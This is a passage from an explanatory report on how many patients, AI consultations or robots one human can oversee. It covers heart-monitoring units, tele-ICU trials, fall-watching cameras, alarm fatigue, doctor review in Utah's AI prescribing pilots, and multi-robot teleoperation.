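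That leaves 207 cases in which the unit failed to give an accurate warning, even with trained staff and good equipment. Another 2,264 patients had an emergency without any such change in the hour beforehand, so even a perfect watcher could not have warned of those from the heart trace alone.

Technicians called the emergency team directly for 105 patients. According to DeWaay, 27 of those patients had a cardiac arrest and 25 regained a heartbeat. All ten who needed an electric shock received it within three minutes. However, the technicians chose when to call, and there was no comparable group whose technicians had to go through a nurse. The hospital had also introduced stricter criteria for telemetry, which reduced the number of patients to watch, so the unit's safety record can't be attributed to central watching alone.

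The workload of bedside nurses also matters. Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) simulated heart emergencies on working wards and found that responses took longer when nurses felt busier, but that nurses' experience made no difference to response times. A hospital could halve the number of patients per watcher and gain nothing if it also cut the number of nurses who answer the calls.

### Remote intensive care

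Remote staff in intensive care have more training and more duties. In a tele-ICU, doctors and nurses in a distant office see patients' vital signs, records and scans, and can look into the room and speak by video link. Software ranks the patients by risk. One intensive care specialist typically covers 60 to 150 patients, and one remote nurse covers 30 to 70. At the Cleveland Clinic, two night teams of doctors and nurses supported almost 300 beds in 11 hospitals (Udeh, Udeh and colleagues, *Telemedicine/Virtual ICU*, 2018).

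These ratios are possible because intensive care wards' own nurses do most of the continuous watching. The remote doctor reviews the sickest patients and answers questions. Someone in the hospital still has to insert breathing tubes and central lines.

Researchers disagree about whether tele-ICUs save lives. In *Association of telemedicine for remote monitoring of intensive care patients with mortality* (2009), Eric Thomas and colleagues compared patients before and after six American intensive care units adopted tele-ICU monitoring. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 12.0% to 9.9%. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, the risk of death was 15% lower, with a margin of error from 29% lower to 3% higher. The study therefore didn't establish a benefit, although a large one remained possible.

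Craig Lilly and colleagues reported more positive results in 2011 from a study of 6,290 patients in seven units. According to Udeh and colleagues, staff with a tele-ICU more often took the routine steps that prevent infections, blood clots and stomach ulcers, which could plausibly save lives without anyone spotting an emergency. Lilly's later *Multicenter Study of ICU Telemedicine Reengineering* covered 118,990 patients in 56 units. After adjustment, the rate of death in hospital was 16% lower with telemedicine.

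Neither the Thomas study nor the Lilly study used random assignment. Intensive care was improving in those years, with better treatment of sepsis and less sedation, so patients treated later would probably have done better even without cameras. A hospital that buys a tele-ICU may also be reorganising its care in other ways. The statistical adjustments account for differences between patients but can't fully separate the effect of the new equipment from the effects of other changes.

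In 2016, Jeremy Kahn and colleagues compared 132 hospitals that adopted tele-ICUs with 389 similar ones that did not. Adoption was associated with 4% lower odds of death within 90 days. But that average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect, because 81% of the adopting hospitals showed no significant difference, 12% had fewer deaths and 6% had more. Large urban hospitals were more likely to improve.

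The largest randomised test, the TELESCOPE trial, took place in Brazil. *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients* (Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17,024 patients in 30 intensive care units that had no routine daily rounds by an intensivist. In half the units, an intensivist joined the local team by video every day to discuss the patients' diagnoses and treatment, supplied treatment guidelines, and held a monthly meeting about the unit's performance. The other half continued as usual.

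Patients stayed 8.1 days on average in the units with remote rounds and 7.1 days in the others. After adjustment, stays were 8.2% longer with remote rounds, with a margin of error from 5.4% shorter to 23.8% longer. The trial suggests that remote rounds are unlikely to shorten stays by much. Deaths and infections did not differ significantly either.

TELESCOPE tested a daily meeting, however, and nobody on the trial's remote team was assigned to watch patients overnight. Its results are a good reason not to assume that daily expert advice will improve care, but they are only weak evidence about whether a remote watcher can catch a sudden emergency.

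*Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025) covers 26 studies, only three of them randomised. The reviewers judged the studies too different to combine into an overall result. Two of the randomised trials found no evidence of a difference in deaths in intensive care, and the third favoured ordinary care. The reviewers rated this evidence as very low in certainty.

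Studies continue to report benefits. *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU*, a Japanese study from 2026, compared patients treated before and after a tele-ICU opened, 26,684 in all, and found fewer deaths and lower costs afterward. *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes* reported that Brazilian COVID-19 patients were less likely to die in intensive care if their cases were discussed in remote rounds on a larger share of their days. Neither study assigned patients at random. In the second, a patient who dies within hours of arrival may never be discussed in a round, so early death can be a cause of low coverage as well as a result of it.

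### Permission to act

Remote doctors can't help much if local staff don't act on their advice. In a programme that ran for 18 months from 1975, specialists at an academic hospital advised by video on 395 patients at Forest City Hospital. They made 3,267 recommendations, and local staff carried out only 30%. The specialists mostly spoke to nurses, who could not change a patient's treatment without an order from the patient's own doctor, who was rarely present.

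Thirty years later, the hospitals in Thomas's study had a similar arrangement. Local doctors gave the remote team full authority over treatment for only 31% of patients. For most of the rest, the team could intervene only if the patient's life was in danger. Kim points out in *Does remote ICU monitoring improve mortality and length of stay?* that the team also worked with incomplete information, because the hospitals did not share doctors' orders and notes in real time and faxed the notes daily.

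A remote team's authority may matter more than how well it detects problems. For example, if the team spots 90% of problems but local staff act on 30% of its advice, patients benefit from 27% of the possible interventions. Detecting every problem would raise that only to 30%, while persuading local staff to act on 60% of the advice would raise it to 54%.

Thomas and colleagues suggested that the remote team's limited authority was one reason for their disappointing result, according to Medical Xpress' *Use of telemedicine for ICU patients not linked with improvement in survival* (2009). The remote team was always allowed to act in a life-threatening emergency, so the explanation fits another finding, that the sickest patients did better with the tele-ICU while less sick patients did no better or even worse. But the doctors chose how much authority to give the remote team, so patients whose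 remote team had more authority may have differed from the others in other ways. A trial would have to assign authority at random to settle the matter.

A remote team is also more useful when the on-site team is away. In one study that Udeh and colleagues describe, 80% of the remote team's interventions took place when the on-site intensive care team was absent. Only 0.6% directly saved a life, but 57% changed the patient's care plan.

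Even a remote clinician with full authority to give orders needs someone at the bedside who can carry them out. In ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024), Adriano Pereira, who co-led TELESCOPE, said some units may have lacked the staff or equipment to benefit from the advice. He also thought the trial relied too much on doctors and too little on nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists.

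His team has since run a second trial, TELESCOPE 2, to test that idea in 25 Brazilian units between January 2024 and January 2026. It combines the daily rounds with remote help from nursing, physiotherapy and pharmacy staff, and with closer management of quality and safety (dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*). Every unit had to have doctors and nurses on site around the clock. The researchers published the analysis plan in October 2026, before they had a final data set. The trial should show whether a broader service works better, but like the first, it does not test continuous watching.

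### Watching for falls

Hospitals also use cameras to watch patients who might fall, such as someone who is confused after an operation and keeps trying to get up. One watcher sees several rooms on a screen. If a patient starts to climb out of bed, the watcher speaks through a loudspeaker and calls a nurse. This resembles watching a robotaxi cabin more than telemetry does, because the watcher has to interpret a person's movements.

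A remote watcher has very little time to notice a patient getting up. Suppose the watcher looks at 12 rooms in turn for two seconds each, and so sees each room once every 24 seconds. If a patient takes 15 seconds to get from lying down to standing, the watcher has roughly a 63% chance of looking at the right room in that time. With 24 rooms, the chance falls to about 31%. Both figures assume that the watcher never answers a phone or pauses to speak to another patient. A movement alarm would improve the odds, but it would also go off whenever a patient turned over or reached for a glass of water.

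In this example, a nurse who is a minute away would arrive too late, so the watcher can only help by speaking to the patient. A patient who has forgotten to ring for help may sit down again when asked. Someone with severe dementia may not understand who is speaking and may stand up to look for them, so these patients still need a person in the room.

A single ward's results can easily exaggerate the benefit of cameras. A ward with 20 occupied beds and three falls for every 1,000 days of patient care would have about 22 falls a year. If it had 16 the year after installing cameras, the hospital could report a 27% reduction, but a drop that size could easily happen by chance. Such a drop is even more likely if the hospital bought the cameras after an unusually bad year, since the next year would probably have been better anyway. A convincing study would need many wards that receive cameras in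 a random order.

Researchers also have to choose a fair comparison. A hospital may introduce cameras to replace sitters, who each stay in the room with one patient. If falls stay the same, the cameras have saved a lot of staff time without making patients less safe. But if nurses keep sitters for the most restless patients and put calmer ones on camera, a low fall rate among the patients on camera doesn't show that cameras work as well as sitters, because those patients were less likely to fall anyway.

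### A sensitive alarm for a rare event

Audible alarms get a watcher's attention much faster than silent ones, so hospitals have been adding more of them for decades, and staff have learned to ignore many of them. Shah and Senapati call this alarm fatigue, a loss of sensitivity to alarms in people who hear too many that require no action. They cite a finding that only 10–20% of clinical alarms need any intervention.

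The problem arises even with very accurate equipment. Take the earlier example of 48 patients with a cardiac emergency about every 54 hours. Suppose the monitor checks each patient once a minute, detects 99% of emergencies, and gives a false alarm in only one check out of 1,000. Then:

- 48 patients × 60 checks × 54 hours ≈ 155,500 checks per emergency
- 155,500 checks ÷ 1,000 ≈ 156 false alarms per emergency

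About one alarm in 157 would be real. The watcher would hear roughly three false alarms an hour and could work several shifts without hearing a real one. A watcher who assumed every alarm was false would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every emergency.

Real hospitals have many more alarms than that. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, meaning they concerned the equipment and not the patient. Each nurse in the two busier departments had 17 or 18 alarms an hour.

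Staff coped mainly by giving priority to the most serious alarms. They confirmed these in a median of 11 seconds and the less serious clinical alarms in 132 seconds, though a quarter of the less serious ones took longer than 14 minutes. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took less than one second longer to confirm the most serious alarms but about 21 seconds longer to confirm the less serious ones. Setting priorities this way is sensible provided the equipment has classified the alarms correctly, but a patient who is slowly getting worse may first trigger an alarm that staff leave until later.

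A human watcher can filter alarms before they reach a nurse, but many of the remaining calls aren't urgent. The Cleveland Clinic's central unit sent wards 410,534 notifications, about 530 for each of its 772 accurate warnings before emergencies. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* reports that around 42% of the notifications concerned problems such as loose electrodes or a lost signal. Non-urgent calls can still matter, because nobody can monitor a patient whose electrode has come off and treating an abnormal rhythm early may prevent an emergency, but the same nurses had to handle all of them.

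Alarm fatigue can kill patients, although nobody knows how many. According to Shah and Senapati, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recorded 80 deaths in alarm-related events from 2009 to 2012, and the US Food and Drug Administration counted 566 from 2005 to 2010. The two counts cover different periods and come from different reporting systems, and hospitals may not recognise or report every case.

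A more sensitive alarm can reduce the number of emergencies that staff catch. Suppose one alarm detects 99% of emergencies but sounds so often that staff respond properly only 90% of the time. Together, the alarm and staff catch 89% of emergencies. An alarm that sounds less often and detects 95%, with staff who respond properly 98% of the time, catches 93%. These response rates are invented. A manufacturer that tests only the alarm would choose the first design, even though patients would be better off with the second.

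### Filtering the alarms

The simplest filter is a short delay. PSNet, an American patient-safety service, describes systems that wait before sounding an alarm, in case the reading returns to normal, and then notify only the clinician responsible for that patient. A ten-second delay would prevent many false alarms caused by coughs or movement. But it would also use half of the 20 seconds that Segall and colleagues allowed for reporting ventricular fibrillation, so hospitals should use longer delays only for less dangerous problems.

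Software can also choose which patients a human looks at. In Cleveland Clinic's *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring*, the cardiologist Daniel Cantillon explains how about a dozen people can look after more than 1,000 patients. An algorithm directs technicians to the few who may need closer attention. They examine those patients' charts, heart traces and vital signs before calling anyone. That is more than 80 patients per person, well above the 48 at which performance suffered in the laboratory. However, Segall's participants had to watch every trace, while these technicians mostly examine cases the software has picked out.

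Having technicians review the patients an algorithm flags is a good use of people, because a technician who reads a chart can tell a harmless oddity from a dangerous change. But the hospital then depends on the algorithm to detect trouble. If it misses a patient, adding more technicians will not help much, since they will be looking at other patients.

An AI filter would have the same strength and weakness. In the example with 156 false alarms per emergency, a filter that removed 90% of them would leave about 16. If it also removed 1% of the real alarms, slightly fewer emergencies would be detected, but watchers would have far more reason to take each alarm seriously. That could well be worthwhile. Shah and Senapati recommend better filtering software as part of a wider redesign of telemetry, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested the whole design and that badly chosen settings could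 hide real emergencies.

Testing such a filter requires many emergencies. If it passed on all 300 emergencies in a test, a hospital could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. At the rate in the example, a unit with 1,000 patients would see 300 cardiac emergencies in about a month, while a ward with 48 patients would take nearly two years.

A robotaxi company would find it harder still, because its passengers are mostly healthy. Suppose one passenger collapses in every 100,000 hours of travel, and a cabin sensor is as accurate as the hospital monitor in the example. With 1,000 occupied cars, the sensor would produce 60 false alarms an hour and one real alarm about every 100 hours, or 6,000 false alarms for each collapse. The car could first ask the passenger to speak or press a button. If 95% responded, agents would have to handle only three false alarms an hour, many of them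 from people who were asleep. But the company would need more than three years to record 300 real collapses and find out how many the system had missed.

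## Can one clinician oversee many AI consultations?

A clinician who oversees AI consultations can often read the transcript after the patient has logged off, whereas someone watching heart traces has to respond to events as they happen. Reading later lets one clinician cover more patients, but the longer the delay, the more can go wrong before anyone qualified sees the transcript.

| Arrangement | When a clinician looks | What can happen first |
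|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | During the conversation | The patient acts on a bad reply within minutes |
| Approval beforehand | Before advice or a prescription reaches the patient | The illness gets worse while the case waits |
| Review afterwards | Hours or days after the patient receives it | The patient takes the wrong medicine until the review |
| Sampling | Later, and only for some cases | Nobody notices the mistake unless the patient reports harm |

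Suppose an AI service wrongly renews a blood-pressure drug that has been making a 70-year-old woman faint. A doctor who had to approve the renewal could stop it. If doctors reviewed renewals weekly, the woman might take the drug for seven more days. If they checked a random 10% of cases each month, there would be a 90% chance that nobody checked hers.

Live supervision is the most demanding arrangement for the clinician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan Health. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. Patients choose whether to use Mo, and the service excludes high-risk conversations. Even so, a patient could be wrongly told that their chest pain is probably a strained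 muscle and go to bed before the doctor reviews the reply.

### Google's simulated clinic

Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested a system in which a doctor approves the AI's medical advice before the patient receives it. The system, called guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, interviews patients by text about their symptoms and medical history, then asks more specific questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses. A separate program checks each of g-AMIE's replies and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A doctor reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

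The researchers had actors play patients in 60 invented cases. The actors went through each case once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care doctor who had recently qualified for independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to avoid giving advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had conducted the interviews, and independent doctors graded the results.

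| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, according to an AI grader | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 20% | 17% |

These results favour g-AMIE, but the comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. Doctors normally discuss possible diagnoses with patients, and those in the study had no training in interviewing by text without giving their opinions. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates how well clinicians perform. Actors playing patients also know their symptoms and answer questions, whereas a real patient may forget to mention a medicine or be too embarrassed to mention drinking.

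Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation did in an earlier study, so a doctor could review about 1.7 cases (1 ÷ 0.6) in the time of one consultation. Reviewers rejected the message in about 7% of cases, and if each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the figure would fall to about 1.5 (1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.07)). That would help a busy clinic, but it is far from one doctor supervising dozens of consultations at once. Doctors found the work tiring, and g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer to review than human-written ones, probably because they were wordier.

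### What the reviewers corrected

Reviewers improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in only four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Judging by the AI grader's figure, the leading diagnosis was wrong in about 11 cases, so reviewers could have improved more than they did. Reviewers often cut g-AMIE's explanation of its diagnosis to shorten the note, and some of the 13 may have been graded worse only because the graders preferred the longer version.

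The independent doctors judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. They usually objected that the reviewer had not edited the notes properly, and rarely that the reviewer had too little information. Having a doctor approve every case therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions, even when the doctor is experienced and knows that researchers are watching.

Reviewers did better with invented or misremembered facts. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that doctors consistently corrected such mistakes, which they can check against the transcript. A question that g-AMIE never asked is harder to spot, because it leaves nothing in the transcript to contradict the note. On average, g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs on each case's checklist,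 more than either human group. A good clinician wouldn't necessarily ask about all of them, but a reviewer could still be missing something important.

The study can't show precisely how often doctors accept wrong AI output, because the researchers used g-AMIE's drafts without changing them. To measure that, they would have to plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the doctors caught.

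The ban on advice also creates a risk while a case waits for review. Vedadi and colleagues count a referral tailored to the patient as individual medical advice. Taken literally, this rule could stop the software from telling someone with crushing chest pain to go to hospital. A service for real patients would need an exception for emergencies, or a clinician ready to take over at once. In interviews, the reviewing doctors said they wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case and contact the patient.

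Some services already use clinician approval with real patients. K Health's chatbot takes the patient's history and suggests diagnoses and treatments, but a clinician reads the transcript and deals with the patient before any prescription goes out.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting companies plan for a time when no doctor sees most cases. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax state rules for a company temporarily while it collects evidence. The AI company Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions under one of these agreements since about January 2026. Its chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks the original prescription in a pharmacy database, asks about medical history, and then either recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.

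In the first phase, a doctor has to authorise every renewal. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that in the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then looked at the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time. The reviewers thought that 31% of the clinical cases the AI had referred to a doctor didn't need referring.

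The 97% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned. The second review could correct a wrong objection, but it could not catch a bad recommendation that the first doctor had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun. Its results should carry more weight than the company's figures.

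In a test before the launch, Doctronic's software matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases (Deseret News, 2026). The later 91% was for renewals, a different task, so it doesn't mean that the software got worse. The difference does suggest that a company should test the task it intends to automate.

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated disagreements between its software and doctors as posing between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. Doctors were still checking everything, so these results provide little evidence of what would happen without them. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

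The original agreement let Doctronic move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Its list had 191 drugs, an average of 1.3 prescriptions per drug, so doctors might never have reviewed a renewal of some of them. Utah has since changed the rule to 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, which is much more sensible. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can cause dangerous ones.

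ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal in July, although Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. The company would then check 10% of cases, and later a random selection, according to Fierce Healthcare.

### From every acne patient to a sample

Utah's agreement with Nolla Health goes beyond renewals by letting the company's AI start a patient on a new medicine. Patients answer questions and upload photographs of their face, and the software assesses the acne and chooses from a short list of creams and gels. Patients pay from $4.99 a month. The pilot started on 5 October 2026 and will last a year.

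In Utah's AI prescribing pilot, oversight loosens as more patients join. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets stricter conditions. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. Nolla can apply for the next stage only after the doctors and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases, with no missed safety exclusions "across hundreds of cases". In the final stage, doctors check at least 10% of cases each month. If the state enforces the requirement for hundreds of cases, 100 patients will not be enough to complete the first stage.

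A hundred cases are also too few to reveal uncommon errors. If the AI makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases, the chance that 100 cases contain none is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

So more than a third of the time, reviewers would see a perfect record from a system that harms one patient in every 100. The chance of a clean record depends heavily on the error rate and the number of cases:

| True error rate | No errors in 100 cases | No errors in 500 cases |
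|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

These figures assume that the reviewing doctors recognise every error. If they recognised only 70%, a system with a 1% error rate would have about a 50% chance of appearing perfect after 100 cases.

Five hundred cases are therefore reasonable for detecting a 1% error rate, but not a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000. That is probably acceptable for mild acne, because the AI can't prescribe pills such as isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects, and most mistakes with a cream will cause irritation or fail to clear the acne. The pilot also excludes anyone under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding patients, and people with severe acne. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says he hopes the service will one day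 accept patients from the age of 13. Results from adults would not be enough to justify that, because a 13-year-old may be less able to describe side effects or follow instructions.

The value of a doctor's review also depends on what the doctor can see. A doctor looking at the photographs might notice a suspicious mole beside the acne. But if a patient doesn't know she is pregnant, neither the AI nor the doctor will learn it from her answers.

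### What a 10% sample misses

Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, with ten serious errors among them. A random 10% sample would include one of those errors on average, and about 35% of the time it would include none. The other errors would be found only through a complaint, a follow-up or a pharmacist's question. Weekly check-ins with patients may find some of them, but a patient who thinks a cream is supposed to burn might not report the burning.

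Sampling works better for measuring common errors than for catching rare ones. If the software makes a particular mistake with one patient a month, a 10% sample would take ten months on average to include a case, and by then the pilot would be nearly over.

Random samples are still necessary because they show how the system performs with ordinary patients. The company should also select cases for review in which the AI was uncertain, the patient had several other conditions, or the severity was close to the pilot's limit. For example, if the 1% of patients most likely to have a serious interaction between medicines are easy to identify, a doctor could check all of them with little extra work.

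Utah also requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which a doctor must again review every case. This safeguard is valuable only if somebody connects the event to the prescription. For example, a man who falls after taking a renewed blood-pressure drug may tell the hospital that he tripped.

### When agreement means little

A serious weakness of Utah's 95% agreement threshold is that careless reviewers make an AI system look safer. If a system is wrong in 8% of cases, a doctor who spots every mistake will agree with it 92% of the time and the system will fail the test, but a doctor who approves everything will agree 100% of the time and the system will pass.

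Even a diligent doctor can approve a bad draft. When 99 drafts out of 100 are fine, looking for the bad one resembles the vigilance tasks that people do poorly. The doctor also sees the draft's answer before thinking about the case, and approving it usually takes less effort than disagreeing. A company that pays the reviewers has a reason to welcome quick approvals, since they save money and bring the next phase closer.

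Planting errors in the AI's drafts would reveal whether reviewers were paying attention. If one draft in 50 contained a deliberate mistake, a doctor who reviewed 300 a week would see six of them. After ten weeks the company would know how many of 60 planted errors the doctor had caught. It could withdraw each of these drafts before it reached a patient. The state should choose the errors, because a company could make them too easy to catch.

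Doctors could also record their own decision before seeing the AI's. This would reduce the AI's influence on them but could use up much of the time that g-AMIE saved. Doing it for a random 5% of cases would be a good compromise, since it would show whether doctors disagree with the AI more often when they decide before seeing its answer.

Formal responsibility is a weaker protection because it doesn't mean that a doctor read the case. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription, even if the doctor only set the protocol the AI follows. The office's agreement with its partners (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to avoid liability for harm. These rules give an injured patient someone to sue and the company a reason to be careful.

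### A patient in crisis

Someone who tells a chatbot at midnight that they have taken an overdose needs software that recognises the danger immediately and a clinician who is free to respond. Reviewing conversations afterwards or checking only a sample cannot protect them. Vedadi and colleagues describe two services with some of this protection. Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, can pass a conversation to a human clinician within minutes. Polaris, from the company Hippocratic AI, makes calls that a nurse might make, such as checking on patients after they leave hospital, while a separate AI program monitors the conversation for safety concerns.

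The number of conversations one clinician can cover depends on how often crises arise and how long each lasts. Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations an hour, two of them with people in crisis, and a clinician spends 45 minutes with each person in crisis. On average, 1.5 clinicians would be busy. With only two on duty, the queueing formula used earlier for robotaxis gives a 64% chance that a person in crisis would have to wait. With five on duty, the chance falls to 2%.

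Those five clinicians would spend about 70% of their time waiting for a call. A company trying to save money might give them transcripts to review in the meantime, which is fine if they can stop as soon as a call comes. It should not count the idle time as waste and cut the team to two.

More clinicians won't help if the software fails to recognise a crisis. Mo excludes high-risk conversations and Utah excludes emergencies, but both exclusions depend on recognising these cases, and a patient may mention suicidal thoughts only after ten minutes of talking about sleep. Nolla's patients can ask for a free consultation with a doctor at any hour, but a person who is confused, very depressed or losing consciousness may not ask.

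### More patients, less review

Supporters of the Utah pilots argue that patients are already harmed because they can't get a doctor's attention. Doctronic's founders wrote that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. They say 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines. But Doctronic's Matt Pavelle attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, including their cost. If the same share applied to the deaths, that would be 37,500 a year, and faster renewals could prevent only some of them.

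Waiting times are a better argument. New patients in large American cities wait an average of about 26 days for an appointment, according to a survey cited by Medical Economics (2026). Someone whose tablets run out tomorrow can't wait that long, although a patient who already has a doctor can often get a renewal without an appointment.

The American College of Physicians objects that a doctor may discover a side effect or a worsening illness when a patient asks for a renewal. This matters especially for older patients who take several medicines. Pavelle says the service suits them well because it checks for drug interactions at every renewal. Software may well do that more reliably than a hurried doctor, but someone with early dementia may forget to mention a fall, and their own doctor may not know about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to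 patients to tell their doctors, although it sends the renewal to a shared record. Utah's limit on the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician is therefore an important safeguard.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, warns that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Much of the promised increase in capacity comes from reading fewer cases. If a review takes three minutes, a doctor can check 160 cases in an eight-hour day. A doctor who reviews only 10% of cases can oversee 1,600 in the same time. At a 1% error rate, 16 of those cases would contain errors, and about 14 of the errors would reach patients without a doctor seeing them.

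However, reading every case may not be worth the time for every medicine. With the same error rate and doctors who catch 70% of mistakes, 1,000 reviews would take 50 hours and prevent seven errors, or about seven hours of work for each. Doctors' scarce time is well spent preventing an error that could stop someone's heart, but not one that would cause a few days of dry skin. Utah could reasonably let Nolla move to having doctors review only a sample of mild acne cases, while requiring Doctronic to keep a doctor's approval for its riskiest drugs, however many cases it handles without error.

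## Can one operator run several care robots?

Neglect time, the period an operator can safely leave a robot unattended, shrinks as the robot's work becomes more physical, while the harm from a delay grows. Some care robots only talk, and an operator could leave one alone for a minute or two without much harm because its software can keep the conversation going. Others also travel around a home and need closer attention, since a resident with a walking frame may step in front of them. A few touch or lift people, and the operator can't safely look away once a robot has its arms around somebody.

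| What the robot does | How long an operator could look away | What a 30-second delay could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to a resident | A minute or more | An awkward silence |
| Moves around the home | Seconds to minutes, depending on who is nearby | A blocked doorway, or a resident who trips |
| Touches or lifts a person | Almost no time | A crushed hand or a serious fall |

These times are rough estimates. Most experiments with one operator and several social robots have involved only conversation, usually with shoppers, museum visitors or students.

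### Four robots and one operator

Dylan Glas, Takayuki Kanda, Hiroshi Ishiguro and Norihiro Hagita began this work in Japan in the 2000s. *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* (2008) describes their first system, in which one person ran up to four robots while the robots talked to people. The operator controlled one robot at a time and monitored the others in the background. Listening is the difficult part, because a person can't follow four conversations at once the way they can glance across four screens.

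The team then took four mobile robots to a shopping arcade. Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2009) explain in *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots* that conversation needs an answer in real time, whereas a robot that needs directions can usually wait. Their software therefore ranked conversation above navigation when robots needed the operator's help. A care home might sometimes need the reverse order, for example if a stopped robot is blocking the door of an occupied toilet.

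*Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes "proactive timing control", a way to keep robots from needing the operator at the same time. Suppose two residents start talking to two robots ten seconds apart, and each robot can make small talk for 100 seconds before it needs the operator for 45. The second resident would wait 35 seconds in silence. If the second robot asks a few more questions first, the resident has a longer chat instead.

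The team tested the method in simulations and in a laboratory. Staggering the conversations doesn't reduce the operator's work, and in this example the second resident still gets a human answer 35 seconds late. That delay is fine for a question about lunch, but a resident who mentions chest pain needs the operator immediately, so the software must be able to abandon its schedule.

How many robots one person can run also depends on how long people are willing to wait. Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2011), in *How many social robots can one operator control?*, combined fan-out with customer satisfaction, simulated a team of robots, and then tried the approach in a shopping mall. Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2013), in *Designing and Implementing a Human–Robot Team for Social Interactions*, developed this into a simulation tool for planning such teams. A care home would also benefit from simulating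 a robot team before buying one, but satisfaction would be a poor measure of success, because a resident who gives up waiting and walks to the toilet alone may be satisfied even though she risks a fall.

### Two booths at an aquarium

A trial at an Osaka aquarium shows how often two conversations need the same operator at once. *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations* (Sakai, Kawata and colleagues, 2024) describes two booths near the exit, each with a pair of small robots. The robots asked visitors which animals they liked. An operator responsible for both booths then spoke through one of the robots to recommend a souvenir.

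Before the operator spoke, the two robots discussed the visitor's tastes, which brought the operator up to date and gave her a little time to prepare. She could step in at any point before a time limit, so she had some freedom to stagger the conversations. If she missed the limit, the robots made the recommendation.

Over 13 days, the researchers compared operator recommendations with fully automatic ones and analysed answers from 391 visitors. Visitors who received operator recommendations were keener to buy the souvenir and more likely to recommend the robots to a friend, but they did not report being more satisfied overall.

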